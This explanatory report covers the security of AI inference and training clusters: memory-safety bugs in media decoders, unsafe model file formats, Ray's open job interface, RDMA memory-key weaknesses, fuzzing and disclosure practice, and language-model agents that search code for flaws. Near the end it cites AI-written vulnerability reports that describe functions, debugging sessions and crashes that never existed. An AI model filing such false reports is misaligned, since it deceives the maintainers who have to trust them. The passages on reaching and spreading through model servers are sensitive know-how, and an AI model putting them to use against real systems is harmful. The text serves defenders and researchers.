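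Suppose a program reserves 1,000 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a picture's caption, but the file declares a caption of 5,000 bytes. If the program copies 5,000 bytes without checking that they fit, the last 4,000 overwrite whatever is next to the buffer, which may include data that controls what the program does next. A program can also leak information by reading too much. If the caption contains only 1,000 bytes but the program returns the declared 5,000, the other 4,000 come from neighbouring memory and may include another customer's prompt.

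Sizes can also go wrong in a multiplication. A program that decodes a picture multiplies width by height to work out how much memory it needs. If it stores the result in 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², so a picture of 65,536 by 65,536 one-byte pixels appears to need no memory at all:

$$65{,}536\times 65{,}536 = 2^{32}\equiv 0 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program then reserves too little memory and writes the pixels anyway. Python checks the bounds of its own lists, but developers write most media decoders in C or C++ for speed and have to add each check by hand.

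Network messages have length fields too. OSV's *CVE-2026-46114* (2026) describes a flaw in a Linux driver that provides RDMA in software, without a special network card. One type of request should contain exactly eight bytes of data, but the driver accepted requests with none and still read eight bytes from beyond the end of the packet. The fix rejects any such request whose data is not eight bytes long. OSV gives the flaw a score of 7.5, entirely for the loss of confidentiality. Halo Security describes a similar flaw in another part of Linux's RDMA software, CVE-2026-64269, where a server accepted a length from the other machine without checking it.

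The best recent example in an inference server is the vLLM takeover through a video link, CVE-2026-22778. An attacker who can write outside a buffer often doesn't know what to overwrite, because modern operating systems load programs at random addresses. A leak of memory contents can reveal those addresses, so the leak and the decoder bug were far more useful together than either was alone. The fourth question also matters here, because if the decoder had run as a separate process with no access to the network or to other customers' requests, the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the rest of the server.

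### Safer model formats

For years, people shared PyTorch models as files that contained pickles, so opening a downloaded model could run a stranger's code. By default, PyTorch now lets such files use only approved functions when it loads them. This blocks the obvious attack, though it relies on the approved functions being harmless and on the filter working.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, removes the instructions altogether. The file starts with an eight-byte number that gives the length of a header. The header is JSON text, and for each array of weights it lists a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where the data starts and ends. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The reader can check each entry with one equation. For an array with dimensions d₁ to dₖ and b bytes per number,

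$$\text{end}-\text{start}=b\prod_{i=1}^{k} d_i .$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 array of two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. If the positions in the header give any other length or point past the end of the file, the reader rejects it.

GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp and many desktop applications use, contains no instructions either. It stores more than safetensors does, including the model's vocabulary and settings, so the program reading the file has more lengths and counts to check, and the mistakes described above can occur in more places.

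A safe format also doesn't help if the operator agrees to run Python code that the model's author supplied with the weights, as some unusual models require. Some datasets have the same weakness. NumPy's array files, for example, can contain pickles, which NumPy loads only if the programmer allows it.

The same questions apply to internal files. SGLang's crash-replay script read pickle files from a folder where the server saved its crash records, so its developers may well have trusted the contents. The CERT Coordination Center warns that an attacker who can write to that folder, or persuade an engineer to open a file, can run code on the engineer's machine. It considers such an attack unlikely but serious.

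### Ray's job interface

Attackers can exploit some components without a parsing mistake, because those components are designed to run other people's code. Ray, which distributes Python work over many machines, has an interface that accepts jobs over the network and runs them, by default without checking who sent them.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) describes this flaw as remote code execution and marks the entry "Disputed". Anyscale, which develops Ray, considers the report irrelevant because, according to its documentation, users should run Ray only in a strictly controlled network. TechTarget reported that Anyscale fixed four other flaws in version 2.8.1 but called this one a feature. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives it a score of 9.8 and also marks it as disputed.

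The security firm Bishop Fox argued that the problem also existed inside a controlled network. According to SecurityWeek, the firm pointed out that administrators could turn on TLS authentication, which makes each side prove its identity with a certificate, but everyone who connected still had full permissions because there was no way to limit some users to, for example, a read-only view of the dashboard. Anyscale closed related reports, saying the behaviour was intended.

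Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who should be able to run jobs. Ray works correctly if that is everyone on the network, as Anyscale assumed. But operators decide who is on the network, and many exposed their servers to the internet. A first wave of attacks on open Ray servers ran from September 2023 to March 2024, when a few thousand were exposed. BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits unpatched Ray AI framework flaw to install* reports that more than 230,000 were reachable from the public internet by November 2025. Attackers had not necessarily broken into all of them.

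Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes the second wave, in which the attackers used Ray's job features to spread from one exposed cluster to the next. They mined cryptocurrency on the hardware and stole data and credentials. They needed no new flaw to spread, because every exposed cluster accepted jobs in the same way.

Ray 2.52.0 added optional token authentication, which is off by default. Ray's *Token Authentication* describes a single fixed token, in effect a shared password, that every request must contain and that operators should set up consistently on every machine. It also warns that the token travels in plain text over unencrypted connections, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it. Anyscale's *Ray security token based authentication* adds that some communication within a single machine needs no token, because Anyscale treats the machine as trusted. The Ray documentation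 still says that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", and that even encrypted connections are no substitute for an isolated network.

### LMDeploy and requests from the inside

Blocking outside connections to Ray does not always keep outsiders from sending it requests. In *server-side request forgery*, an attacker on the internet causes a server inside the private network to send a request for them. An internal service such as Ray then receives the request from a machine whose connections it already accepts.

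LMDeploy, another open-source inference server, had a flaw of this kind in 2026. In any inference server, such a flaw is most likely to involve the picture links in users' requests, which can point to addresses inside the private network. On a rented cloud machine, one such address often belongs to a service that gives the machine temporary passwords for storage and other resources.

The damage depends on what kind of request the attacker can trigger. Fetching a picture normally sends a read request, which can let the attacker find out which internal services exist, or obtain those passwords if the server returns what it fetched. Submitting a job to Ray requires sending data, so a picture link alone would usually not start one. To prevent the attack, the server has to look up where each link leads, refuse private addresses, and repeat the check for every redirect.

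A defender has to check more than the firewall rules, because every program that fetches links for users is a possible route to whatever that program can reach.

### RDMA and its memory keys

RDMA carries the heaviest traffic in a large cluster, and its security depends more on a trusted network than Ray's does. Many clusters run RDMA over InfiniBand, a network built for the purpose. Others use RoCE v2. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that RoCE v2 puts RDMA messages into ordinary internet packets, which routers can forward well beyond one group of machines.

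Before a transfer, a program registers a region of its memory with the network card and receives a *memory key*, a number that stands for permission to use the region. The program gives the key and the region's address to its partner. When a request arrives, the receiving card makes several checks, which *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) lists in order. The card first verifies checksums that reveal damaged packets. It then looks up the connection number, confirms that the sender's network address matches, and compares the packet's sequence number with the one it expects next. Finally, it checks that the memory key allows this connection to use this region, and then reads or writes the memory.

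None of these steps proves who sent the packet. Sequence numbers exist to detect lost packets, and anyone with a valid memory key and the right address can read or change memory on another machine, as *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption. The key travels inside the request, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it.

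Researchers at ETH Zurich have examined these weaknesses most closely. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, a protected version of the protocol, because the tokens in each message gave only weak protection. In *ReDMArk* (2021), Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues tested how an attacker without the keys could get past the checks. They found ten weaknesses and built six attacks, including packet forgery and unauthorized memory access. The list that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code shows a common cause: numbers that should have been hard to guess followed a pattern. Cards generated memory keys with too little randomness and started from the same state after each restart. Connection numbers went up by one each time, and memory regions lay next to one another.

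In 2022, *NeVerMore* went further by showing that a user without administrator rights could insert packets into other users' connections on the same network card, even those of the operating system. Two design decisions made this possible. RDMA packets identify the receiving connection but not the sending one, and the cards let two users on one machine set up connections to the same destination, so the receiver could not tell their packets apart. Encrypting the link with IPsec, a standard method, didn't prevent the attack because both users shared the same encrypted channel.

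The sequence number has 24 bits, which gives 16,777,216 possible values. The researchers' tool tried them all in 1.6 seconds, or about ten million per second. At that rate, trying every value of a proper 128-bit authentication code would take roughly 10²⁴ years. Taranov and colleagues suggested adding the sender's connection number to each packet, but this requires a change to the standard.

For the attack through IPsec, their attacker had to share a machine and its network card with the victim, without any virtual separation of the card. On large GPU clusters, one customer often has whole machines, which rules out such sharing. The second attacker they considered, who has administrator rights on a different machine in the same network, fits these clusters better. This attacker can also forge packets, but IPsec stops them.

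The basic design has not changed since. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes memory keys and sequence numbers as insufficient protection and existing connections as easy to hijack. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* warns that one leaked key or an overly large memory region could let one cloud customer read another's data, undetected by software on the victim's machine. Other studies, including *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) and *LoRDMA*, found ways to slow other users' traffic.

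### The trusted-network argument

The developers of these services give much the same reply to such findings. They say they designed the software for a closed network in which every machine belongs to the same owner, and that checking each message would slow down work that depends on speed. This is reasonable, because a thousand machines that average their gradients many times an hour gain nothing from checking one another's messages as long as nobody else can connect. The PyTorch maintainers state openly in their security policy that the software is meant for such a network, as Anyscale does for Ray. Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, similarly describes InfiniBand as designed for a single trusted administrative domain, with many users but no hostile ones.

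The argument depends on the network being closed, and it often isn't. The exposed Ray servers are one example, and some rented clusters are another. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that mainly rent out GPUs. InfiniBand separates customers through *partitions*, groups of machines that can communicate only with one another. On one cluster, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, and the testers could see 532 host names and endpoints, some of which revealed other customers. On another, the testers could find 80 machines on the network, even though their own four could not reach one another.

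In the first case, the testers stopped once they could see a machine's name, which is much less access than reading its memory. They also chose the worst cases for their article, so it does not show how common the mistake is. But RDMA relies on the partition to block outsiders, and these partitions failed without the customers noticing. A customer trying to follow the developers' advice to use a closed network would have believed they were doing so.

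Oracle's account shows how much work it takes to secure a closed network when customers have administrator rights on their machines. Partition membership depends on each card's hardware identifier, which Oracle found an administrator could change. The company now records the identifiers at the factory and gives the network's controller a complete map of which card belongs at each port. A card that appears at the wrong port loses its connection. Oracle also sets a separate management key for every device, changes the keys daily, and configures the cards so that a customer's machine cannot send the commands that control the network. Installing InfiniBand and assigning partitions does not provide any of these protections.

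Even perfect partitions only isolate customers from one another. Every machine in an Oracle customer's cluster is a full member of that customer's partition, which training requires. An attacker who takes over one machine, through a video link or a malicious package, is therefore inside the network that the developers assumed they could trust. The attacker can then submit jobs to Ray, send pickles to SGLang's internal sockets and connect to PyTorch's distributed services, unless the operator has restricted traffic between the machines.

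An attacker who controls one machine can still gain by spreading to others. One inference server receives only the prompts of the users it serves, while control of the whole cluster gives access to everyone's. Wider access also makes the attacker harder to remove, because the operator can no longer restore one machine and assume that the rest are clean. A developer could answer that the attacker has already won with the first machine, but this applies only to theft of the weights. It is fairly convincing where each worker holds a full copy, and weaker for the largest models, which operators divide among many machines.

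Adding a password to these services gives limited protection. Every machine that uses Ray must hold its token, and the same is true of the secret key for TensorRT-LLM's message check. Both keep out strangers who reach the network by mistake or through a badly configured partition, but an attacker who controls a machine in the cluster can read the secret there and use it. Replacing pickle with msgpack works against this attacker too, because msgpack has no instructions to abuse. The attacker can still send false data, and a parsing bug could still turn that data into an attack, but a valid key is no longer enough to run commands on other machines. Ray exists to run code, so it can't be fixed this way, and its operators have to limit which machines can submit jobs and what those jobs can access.

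## Finding flaws nobody has reported

To find flaws that no database lists, a security team has to examine the software itself. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. By those figures, a carefully reviewed program of a million lines has between 30 and 2,000 bugs, and some of them will be vulnerabilities.

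No team can study hundreds of packages in depth. The four questions used for reported flaws also help narrow the search, and on an inference server they usually lead to the media decoders, model loaders and internal message sockets. The team then chooses a method based on the kind of mistake it expects and how much time it has.

### Reading code and searching it automatically

A team usually starts by reading the code, beginning where outside data enters. They follow the data from function to function and note at each step which values an outsider controls and what the programmer assumed about them. For an image link sent to vLLM, they would read the code that handles the web request, then the code that fetches the image, then the decoder.

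Reading code can find logic errors that cause no crash, such as the one X41's auditors found in vLLM's key check. But it is slow and needs experienced people, who can still miss a mistake if they make the same assumption as the programmer. According to Ablon and Bogart, some research groups never use automated tools and claim that manual work leads them to flaws that are better hidden. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that a breadth-first search, looking at many targets briefly before studying any in depth, works better for larger teams.

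*Static analysis* uses a program to examine code without running it. The simplest tools search for a pattern, such as a call to pickle. Better ones trace untrusted data from its source, such as a network socket, to operations where it could do harm, and report each path that lacks a check. GitHub's CodeQL lets a researcher write one rule for finding such paths and apply it to many projects. GitHub (2023) still counted CodeQL among its security team's most effective tools after the team had added others, including fuzzing.

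Static analysis covers code that rarely runs, such as error handling. It has more trouble with Python, where a program can decide at run time which function to call, and with behavior that depends on how the software is installed. A tool that read only the source code would have made the same mistake as a human auditor about who could reach SGLang's socket. No tool can be right about every possible program, so toolmakers must accept some missed flaws, some false alarms, or both. False alarms take the most time. If a tool reports 1,000 possible flaws and an engineer needs 15 minutes for each, the review takes 250 hours, even if only five are real.

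### The fuzzing loop

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes fuzzing as repeatedly running a program with generated inputs that may be malformed. It works especially well on programs that read a picture, video or model file, process it and stop. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program each input reaches.

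For example, in an invented file format for short notes, byte 1 must be the letter T and byte 2 the letter Y. Byte 3 gives the type of note, where 2 means a caption, and byte 4 gives the length of the text that follows. The parser checks the bytes in order and stops at the first wrong one. For a caption, it reserves 16 bytes of memory and copies in the number of bytes given in byte 4, adding zeros if the file ends early. The programmer forgot to check whether that number is more than 16.

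1. *Choose an input.* The fuzzer keeps a collection of files, the corpus, and picks one. At the start, the corpus holds a single file of eight zero bytes.
2. *Alter it.* The fuzzer changes a random byte to a random value. At some point it changes byte 1 to T.
3. *Run it.* The parser contains extra instructions, added when the tester compiled it, that record which code runs.
4. *Keep it if it reaches new code.* With T in place, the parser checks byte 2 for the first time, so the fuzzer adds the file to the corpus. It discards files that reach nothing new.
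5. *Record failures.* If the parser crashes, the fuzzer saves the file separately. Either way, it goes back to step 1.

Later the corpus gains a file that starts with T and Y, and then one that also has type 2. When the fuzzer changes byte 4 of that file to 200, the parser writes 184 bytes past the end of its buffer. Such a write doesn't always cause a crash, so testers usually add a *sanitizer*, which inserts checks into the program to expose bugs (Böhme and Cadar, *Fuzzing*, 2020).

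Keeping partial successes saves time. A fuzzer that wrote purely random files would get the first three bytes right about once in 17 million (256³) attempts. The coverage-guided fuzzer needs only one correct change at a time. With eight bytes to choose from and 256 values for each, it has a 1 in 2,048 chance of making the next necessary change. Three changes take about 6,100 runs on average if the fuzzer always works on its most advanced file. At 1,000 runs per second, that takes about six seconds, compared with more than four and a half hours for the random fuzzer.

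Real fuzzers spread their attempts over the whole corpus, which slows them down, but they start from better material than zeros, such as sample pictures or recorded network messages. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects by fuzzing on over 25,000 machines. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, the open-source part of this work. They found that the service often discovered bugs quickly and developers often fixed them quickly.

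Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that fuzzers detected bugs more often in C++ and Rust, and took longer to detect them in Python. Inference servers combine Python with libraries in C and C++, so a team may do better to fuzz the libraries and read the Python code.

### What fuzzers miss

Machine time is cheap, but code stays untested until somebody writes a *harness*, a small program that passes each input to it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of GStreamer, a media framework. OSS-Fuzz had tested GStreamer for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which together reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses.

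A project can also have good coverage and still depend on an untested library. The PDF library Poppler had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the Linux document viewer that uses Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, and the OSS-Fuzz build left DjVuLibre out. The same researcher found a critical flaw in it, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a machine when a user opened a file. vLLM's bundled video decoder is the same kind of dependency, and a team that fuzzes only the packages it knows about would overlook it.

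Running a line of code does not test every value that can pass through it. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without a failure, although the function divides by zero if a length field is exactly 4,312. GitHub recommends reaching more than 90% of the code and then steering the fuzzer towards unusual values of selected variables. Fuzzers can still miss some flaws. Triggering one in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, takes an input of more than two gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. A demonstration of a Poppler flaw took 12 hours to run, but fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds.

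A fuzzer also detects only the kinds of failure that someone has defined for it. An inference server that answers requests lacking an API key keeps running normally, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the flaw.

### Solving for an input

*Symbolic execution* helps when a fuzzer gets stuck at a check that random changes rarely pass. The tool treats the input bytes as unknowns and collects the conditions that lead to a chosen place in the code. For the overflow in the note parser, the conditions are

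$$b_1=84,\quad b_2=89,\quad b_3=2,\quad b_4>16,$$

where 84 and 89 are the codes for T and Y. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy such conditions, produces a suitable file at once, without thousands of attempts.

This works well for short pieces of code, but a program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ paths (more than a billion), and loops add more. The tool also needs a model of everything the code calls, including the operating system and any device, which makes a GPU driver a difficult target. Teams therefore tend to use it on a single check that the fuzzer can't get past, and use the fuzzer for the rest. If the check is a checksum, removing it from the test version is often easier, as GitHub does before fuzzing.

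### Variants of old flaws and traces of new fixes

The easiest search starts from a known flaw. Researchers work out what the programmer did wrong and look for the same mistake elsewhere, as Oligo did with ShadowMQ. Many researchers believe that where there is one flaw there are others, and Ablon and Bogart report that many tend to start examining a piece of code as soon as a flaw in it is published. A variant search can take an afternoon with a good static analysis rule, but it finds only mistakes that resemble the original.

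In *patch comparison*, the team compares a new version of a program with the old one. A new length check suggests that the old version lacked one. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, or remove one by accident while rewriting code, so the comparison can reveal flaws without CVEs in older versions. It can also show that a fix is incomplete, but it cannot find flaws in unchanged code. The team can read the changes directly in open-source software, but in closed software it must first reconstruct what the machine code does, which is slower.

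Attackers can make the same comparison. A fix protects the machines that install it and points attackers to the flaw on those that don't.

### When to stop

A fuzzer can run forever, and a week without crashes doesn't show that the program has no flaws. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. Behaviours of the program take the place of species, and inputs take the place of captured animals. If the fuzzer has run *n* inputs and has seen *f*₁ behaviours exactly once, then

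$$P(\text{next input shows new behaviour})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because *f*₁ of the *n* inputs showed behaviour that occurred exactly once, so an input picked at random from the *n* has a probability of *f*₁/*n* of showing behaviour that none of the others showed. The next input is compared with *n* earlier inputs instead of *n* − 1, so its probability of showing new behaviour is nearly the same.

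With 50 such behaviours in 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input reveals something new is 50/10,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. At 1,000 inputs per second, a fuzzer runs 200,000 inputs in 200 seconds, so an attacker with the same fuzzer could expect to find something new every few minutes. The team should therefore continue fuzzing.

Böhme tested the idea on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used picture library, with AFL. Here a behaviour is a path through the code.

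| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses a related formula, in which *f*₂ counts the paths seen twice:

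$$\text{paths not yet found}\approx\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

After one day, this gave an estimate of about 107 missing paths and roughly 5,200 in total. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, almost 200 more than predicted, and no crashes. The estimate was somewhat low, but it was much more informative than the time since the last discovery, which AFL displays and which can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

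The chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a flaw, because most new paths are harmless. This assumes that the tester's tools would recognise the flaw. The bound applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files. If a checksum blocked every altered file, the estimate *f*₁/*n* would quickly fall towards zero while most of the program remained untested.

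Coverage-guided fuzzers also violate an assumption of the method, because each discovery changes what they try next. In Böhme's test, the forecast statement coverage after 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual coverage was 83.3%. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) shows that researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates.

The decision to stop fuzzing also depends on money. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of each run, the cost of handling each bug and the one-time cost of the equipment with the cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented. When the fuzzer rarely finds new behaviour, a new harness or different starting files will often achieve more than another week of fuzzing. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two related picture programs, had already been extensively fuzzed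 and reviewed when they joined OSS-Fuzz. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425. A team also has to start again when the code changes, which can be every nine days for vLLM.

### The exponential cost of the next flaw

Adding machines helps a fuzzer less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs with AFL and LibFuzzer, another popular fuzzer. A fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time with twice as many machines, but it needs exponentially more machines to find more flaws in the same time. Each additional flaw might therefore require doubling the number of machines again.

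The reason lies in how rare the remaining flaws are. If an input triggers flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Suppose one flaw appears once in a million inputs, another once in ten million and a third once in a hundred million. A fuzzer finds the most common flaw first, and each of the others takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before.

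Böhme and Falk apply this law to an imagined case in which Google's fuzzing on 25,000 machines stops finding bugs. Google switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, and might find fewer. This favours a defender who fuzzes early and fixes the bugs found. But the law applies only when both sides use the same fuzzer in the same way. An attacker who has a better harness or reads the code can find a flaw that the defender's fuzzer would rarely find, without extra machines.

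The researchers estimated results for thousands of machines by taking records from single machines and dividing the times. This assumes that machines cooperate without loss, so finding flaws should take more computing power in practice. The pattern was also less regular for some programs. With AFL on the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, while coverage of libxml2 suddenly rose after a long slow phase. The experiments used known vulnerabilities in only 25 programs, so the evidence on code coverage is much broader than the evidence on flaws.

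### From crash to vulnerability

A fuzzing run can produce thousands of crash files that come from a handful of mistakes. The team first runs each file again to reproduce the crash. Some crashes don't recur, for example because they depended on the timing of two processes. Shirai and Nourry found that these crashes were more frequent in the language Go and rare in Rust. The team then removes whatever the crash doesn't need from the file. In the note parser, the four bytes T, Y, 2 and 200 are enough. A file this small makes it easier to find the cause, which often lies well before the place where the program stopped. Crashes with the same cause count as one flaw.

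Next the team judges *reachability*, which is whether the file can trigger the flaw in the real program. The harness may have called a function in a way that the real program never does, or an earlier check may reject the file. If the flaw is reachable, the team asks who could send the program such a file, as it would for a reported flaw.

Finally, the team judges *severity* by asking what an attacker could achieve. Many crashes only let an attacker stop the program. For example, the program may try to read from an address that doesn't exist, and the operating system ends it. An attacker may also be able to write outside a buffer without controlling what goes there. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw that lets an attacker move around in a file system, but the attacker gains nothing because the program only ever opens one fixed file. Even a plain crash can matter on an inference server, since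 one request that stops the server affects every customer on it.

A crash that looks harmless can become useful to an attacker when combined with another flaw, as the memory leak did in the vLLM takeover. So it often makes sense to fix a memory error without first proving that someone could exploit it. The proof can take weeks, while a fix such as adding a length check may take minutes.

### How long flaws stay hidden

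Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and excluded another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. RAND counts any flaw without a public fix as a zero-day, even if the maintainer knows about it.

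The average time before the flaw behind an exploit became public was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). Individual exploits varied much more, with a quarter lasting less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. The researchers found no feature that predicted a long life, whether the type of flaw, the platform or the availability of the source code. The group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw.

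The study also measured how often outsiders found and published the same flaws. The median was 0.9% of the stock over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years. A rediscovery rate quoted without its period can therefore look negligible or alarming.

If exploits died at a constant rate, an average lifetime of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% died each year. The yearly rate of 5.7% is lower, probably because it is a median over years that varied widely, while the lifetime comes from a separate statistical model.

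All the data came from one anonymous group, whose choice of targets may have been unusual. Some exploits that counted as secret may have been known to others who kept quiet, which would make the true rediscovery rate higher. An exploit can also combine several flaws, and fixing any one of them disables it. Most importantly, Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock with public reports because no rival's stock was available, so the figures don't measure how often two governments hold the same flaw. The records also end in March 2016, long before language models could search code for flaws.

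### Whether to disclose or keep a flaw

These figures matter to governments, which use unreported flaws for espionage, police work and tests of their own defences. In the United States, agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it. In 2014 the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, listed the questions officials consider, including how widely people use the software, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, whether the government would notice such an attack, how badly it needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

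Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if flaws really last a long time and others rarely find them, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them. Ablon and Bogart see two possible explanations for the low rediscovery rate, and both support keeping flaws secret to some extent. Flaws may be so numerous that fixing one barely protects anyone, because an attacker can use another. Or they may be so hard to find that an adversary is unlikely to discover the same one.

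But if the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% each year, it reaches about 25% after five years. Even a small percentage of a large stock can be many flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret could account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. This upper limit depends on a guess at how many flaws the National Security Agency holds. The paper also drew published criticism and was later revised, as Schneier (2017) notes in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. Still, the two studies can both be right, since most secret flaws could stay secret while the few that others find do serious damage.

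The average rate is also a poor guide to a flaw in a popular inference server. Many researchers examine the same few projects, which copy code from one another, so someone who finds a flaw in one has a reason to check the rest. The possible harm is large too, because many companies may rely on the same server software to protect their weights and prompts.

An operator that finds such a flaw while checking its own system gains nothing from leaving others exposed, unless it wants to attack them. If it fixed only its own copy and told no one, it would have to reapply the fix to every new version, and the maintainers could not catch mistakes in it. The argument for keeping flaws secret therefore applies mainly to intelligence agencies and is much weaker for defenders.

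### Coordinated disclosure

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainers and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. The report normally names the affected versions, explains the cause and includes a small input that reproduces the failure. The maintainers confirm the flaw, prepare and test a fix, and request a CVE identifier. Both sides then publish on an agreed date, so operators learn about the flaw and the fix together. Finders often set a 90-day deadline, because a maintainer could otherwise delay indefinitely while users remained exposed.

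The alternative is *full disclosure*, in which the finder publishes the flaw at once. Ablon and Bogart mention that finders may choose it because a vendor is stubborn or because they want publicity. Operators can protect themselves immediately, for example by turning off the affected feature, but attackers get the same information before a fix exists.

AI software complicates the private stage. A flaw in a shared library such as Starlette affects projects its maintainers may never have heard of. A flaw in copied code can require separate reports to several projects, as ShadowMQ did. If one project publishes its fix early, anyone can compare the code before and after the fix and look for the same flaw in the others. Open-source maintainers therefore often prepare a fix in a private copy of the code and publish it only when the new release is ready.

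When maintainers don't answer, whoever found the flaw can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center to contact them. If necessary, the coordinator can publish the flaw without the maintainers' involvement, as happened with the SGLang flaw of July 2026.

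## How AI models have changed the search for flaws and the time left to fix them

Fuzzing takes little human effort but ignores what the code means, and reading code requires experienced people, who are scarce. A *language-model agent* is a model that can use tools such as a command line and a debugger. It can read code as an auditor does, then run the program to test its conclusions. In 2026 such agents found thousands of flaws in software that people and fuzzers had examined for years, and maintainers have so far fixed a small fraction of them.

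### How an agent searches

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. The researchers put a program and its source code into a container without internet access and ask the agent, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent then works in a loop:

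1. *Read.* It reads the code and follows outside data through it.
2. *Form a hypothesis.* It might suspect, for example, that a length field reaches a copy operation without a check.
3. *Test.* It writes an input that should trigger the mistake and runs the program on it.
4. *Check.* A sanitizer, the tool that exposes memory errors during fuzzing, shows whether one occurred. If not, the agent revises its hypothesis or looks elsewhere.
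5. *Report.* It describes the flaw and includes the input that reproduces it.

Many agents with the same instruction would keep finding the same flaw, so the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses data from the internet gets a 5. Each agent starts from a different file, with the highest-rated files first. Another copy of the model then reads the reports and filters out trivial ones.

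One of the flaws shows that reading code can find what fuzzing misses. It was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-decoding library that people have fuzzed heavily. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of pieces called slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535 and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice", but the slice counter has no such limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty place in the table as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

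Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that alters them will practically never reach that number. Someone reading the code can find the flaw by noticing that the table and the counter have different limits. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers rewrote the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. The whole search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and turned up several other flaws.

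### Why an automatic check matters

Language models can write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool and library that runs on billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examines one such report, which named a function that was not in the code, quoted a debugging session that never took place and described a crash that did not happen.

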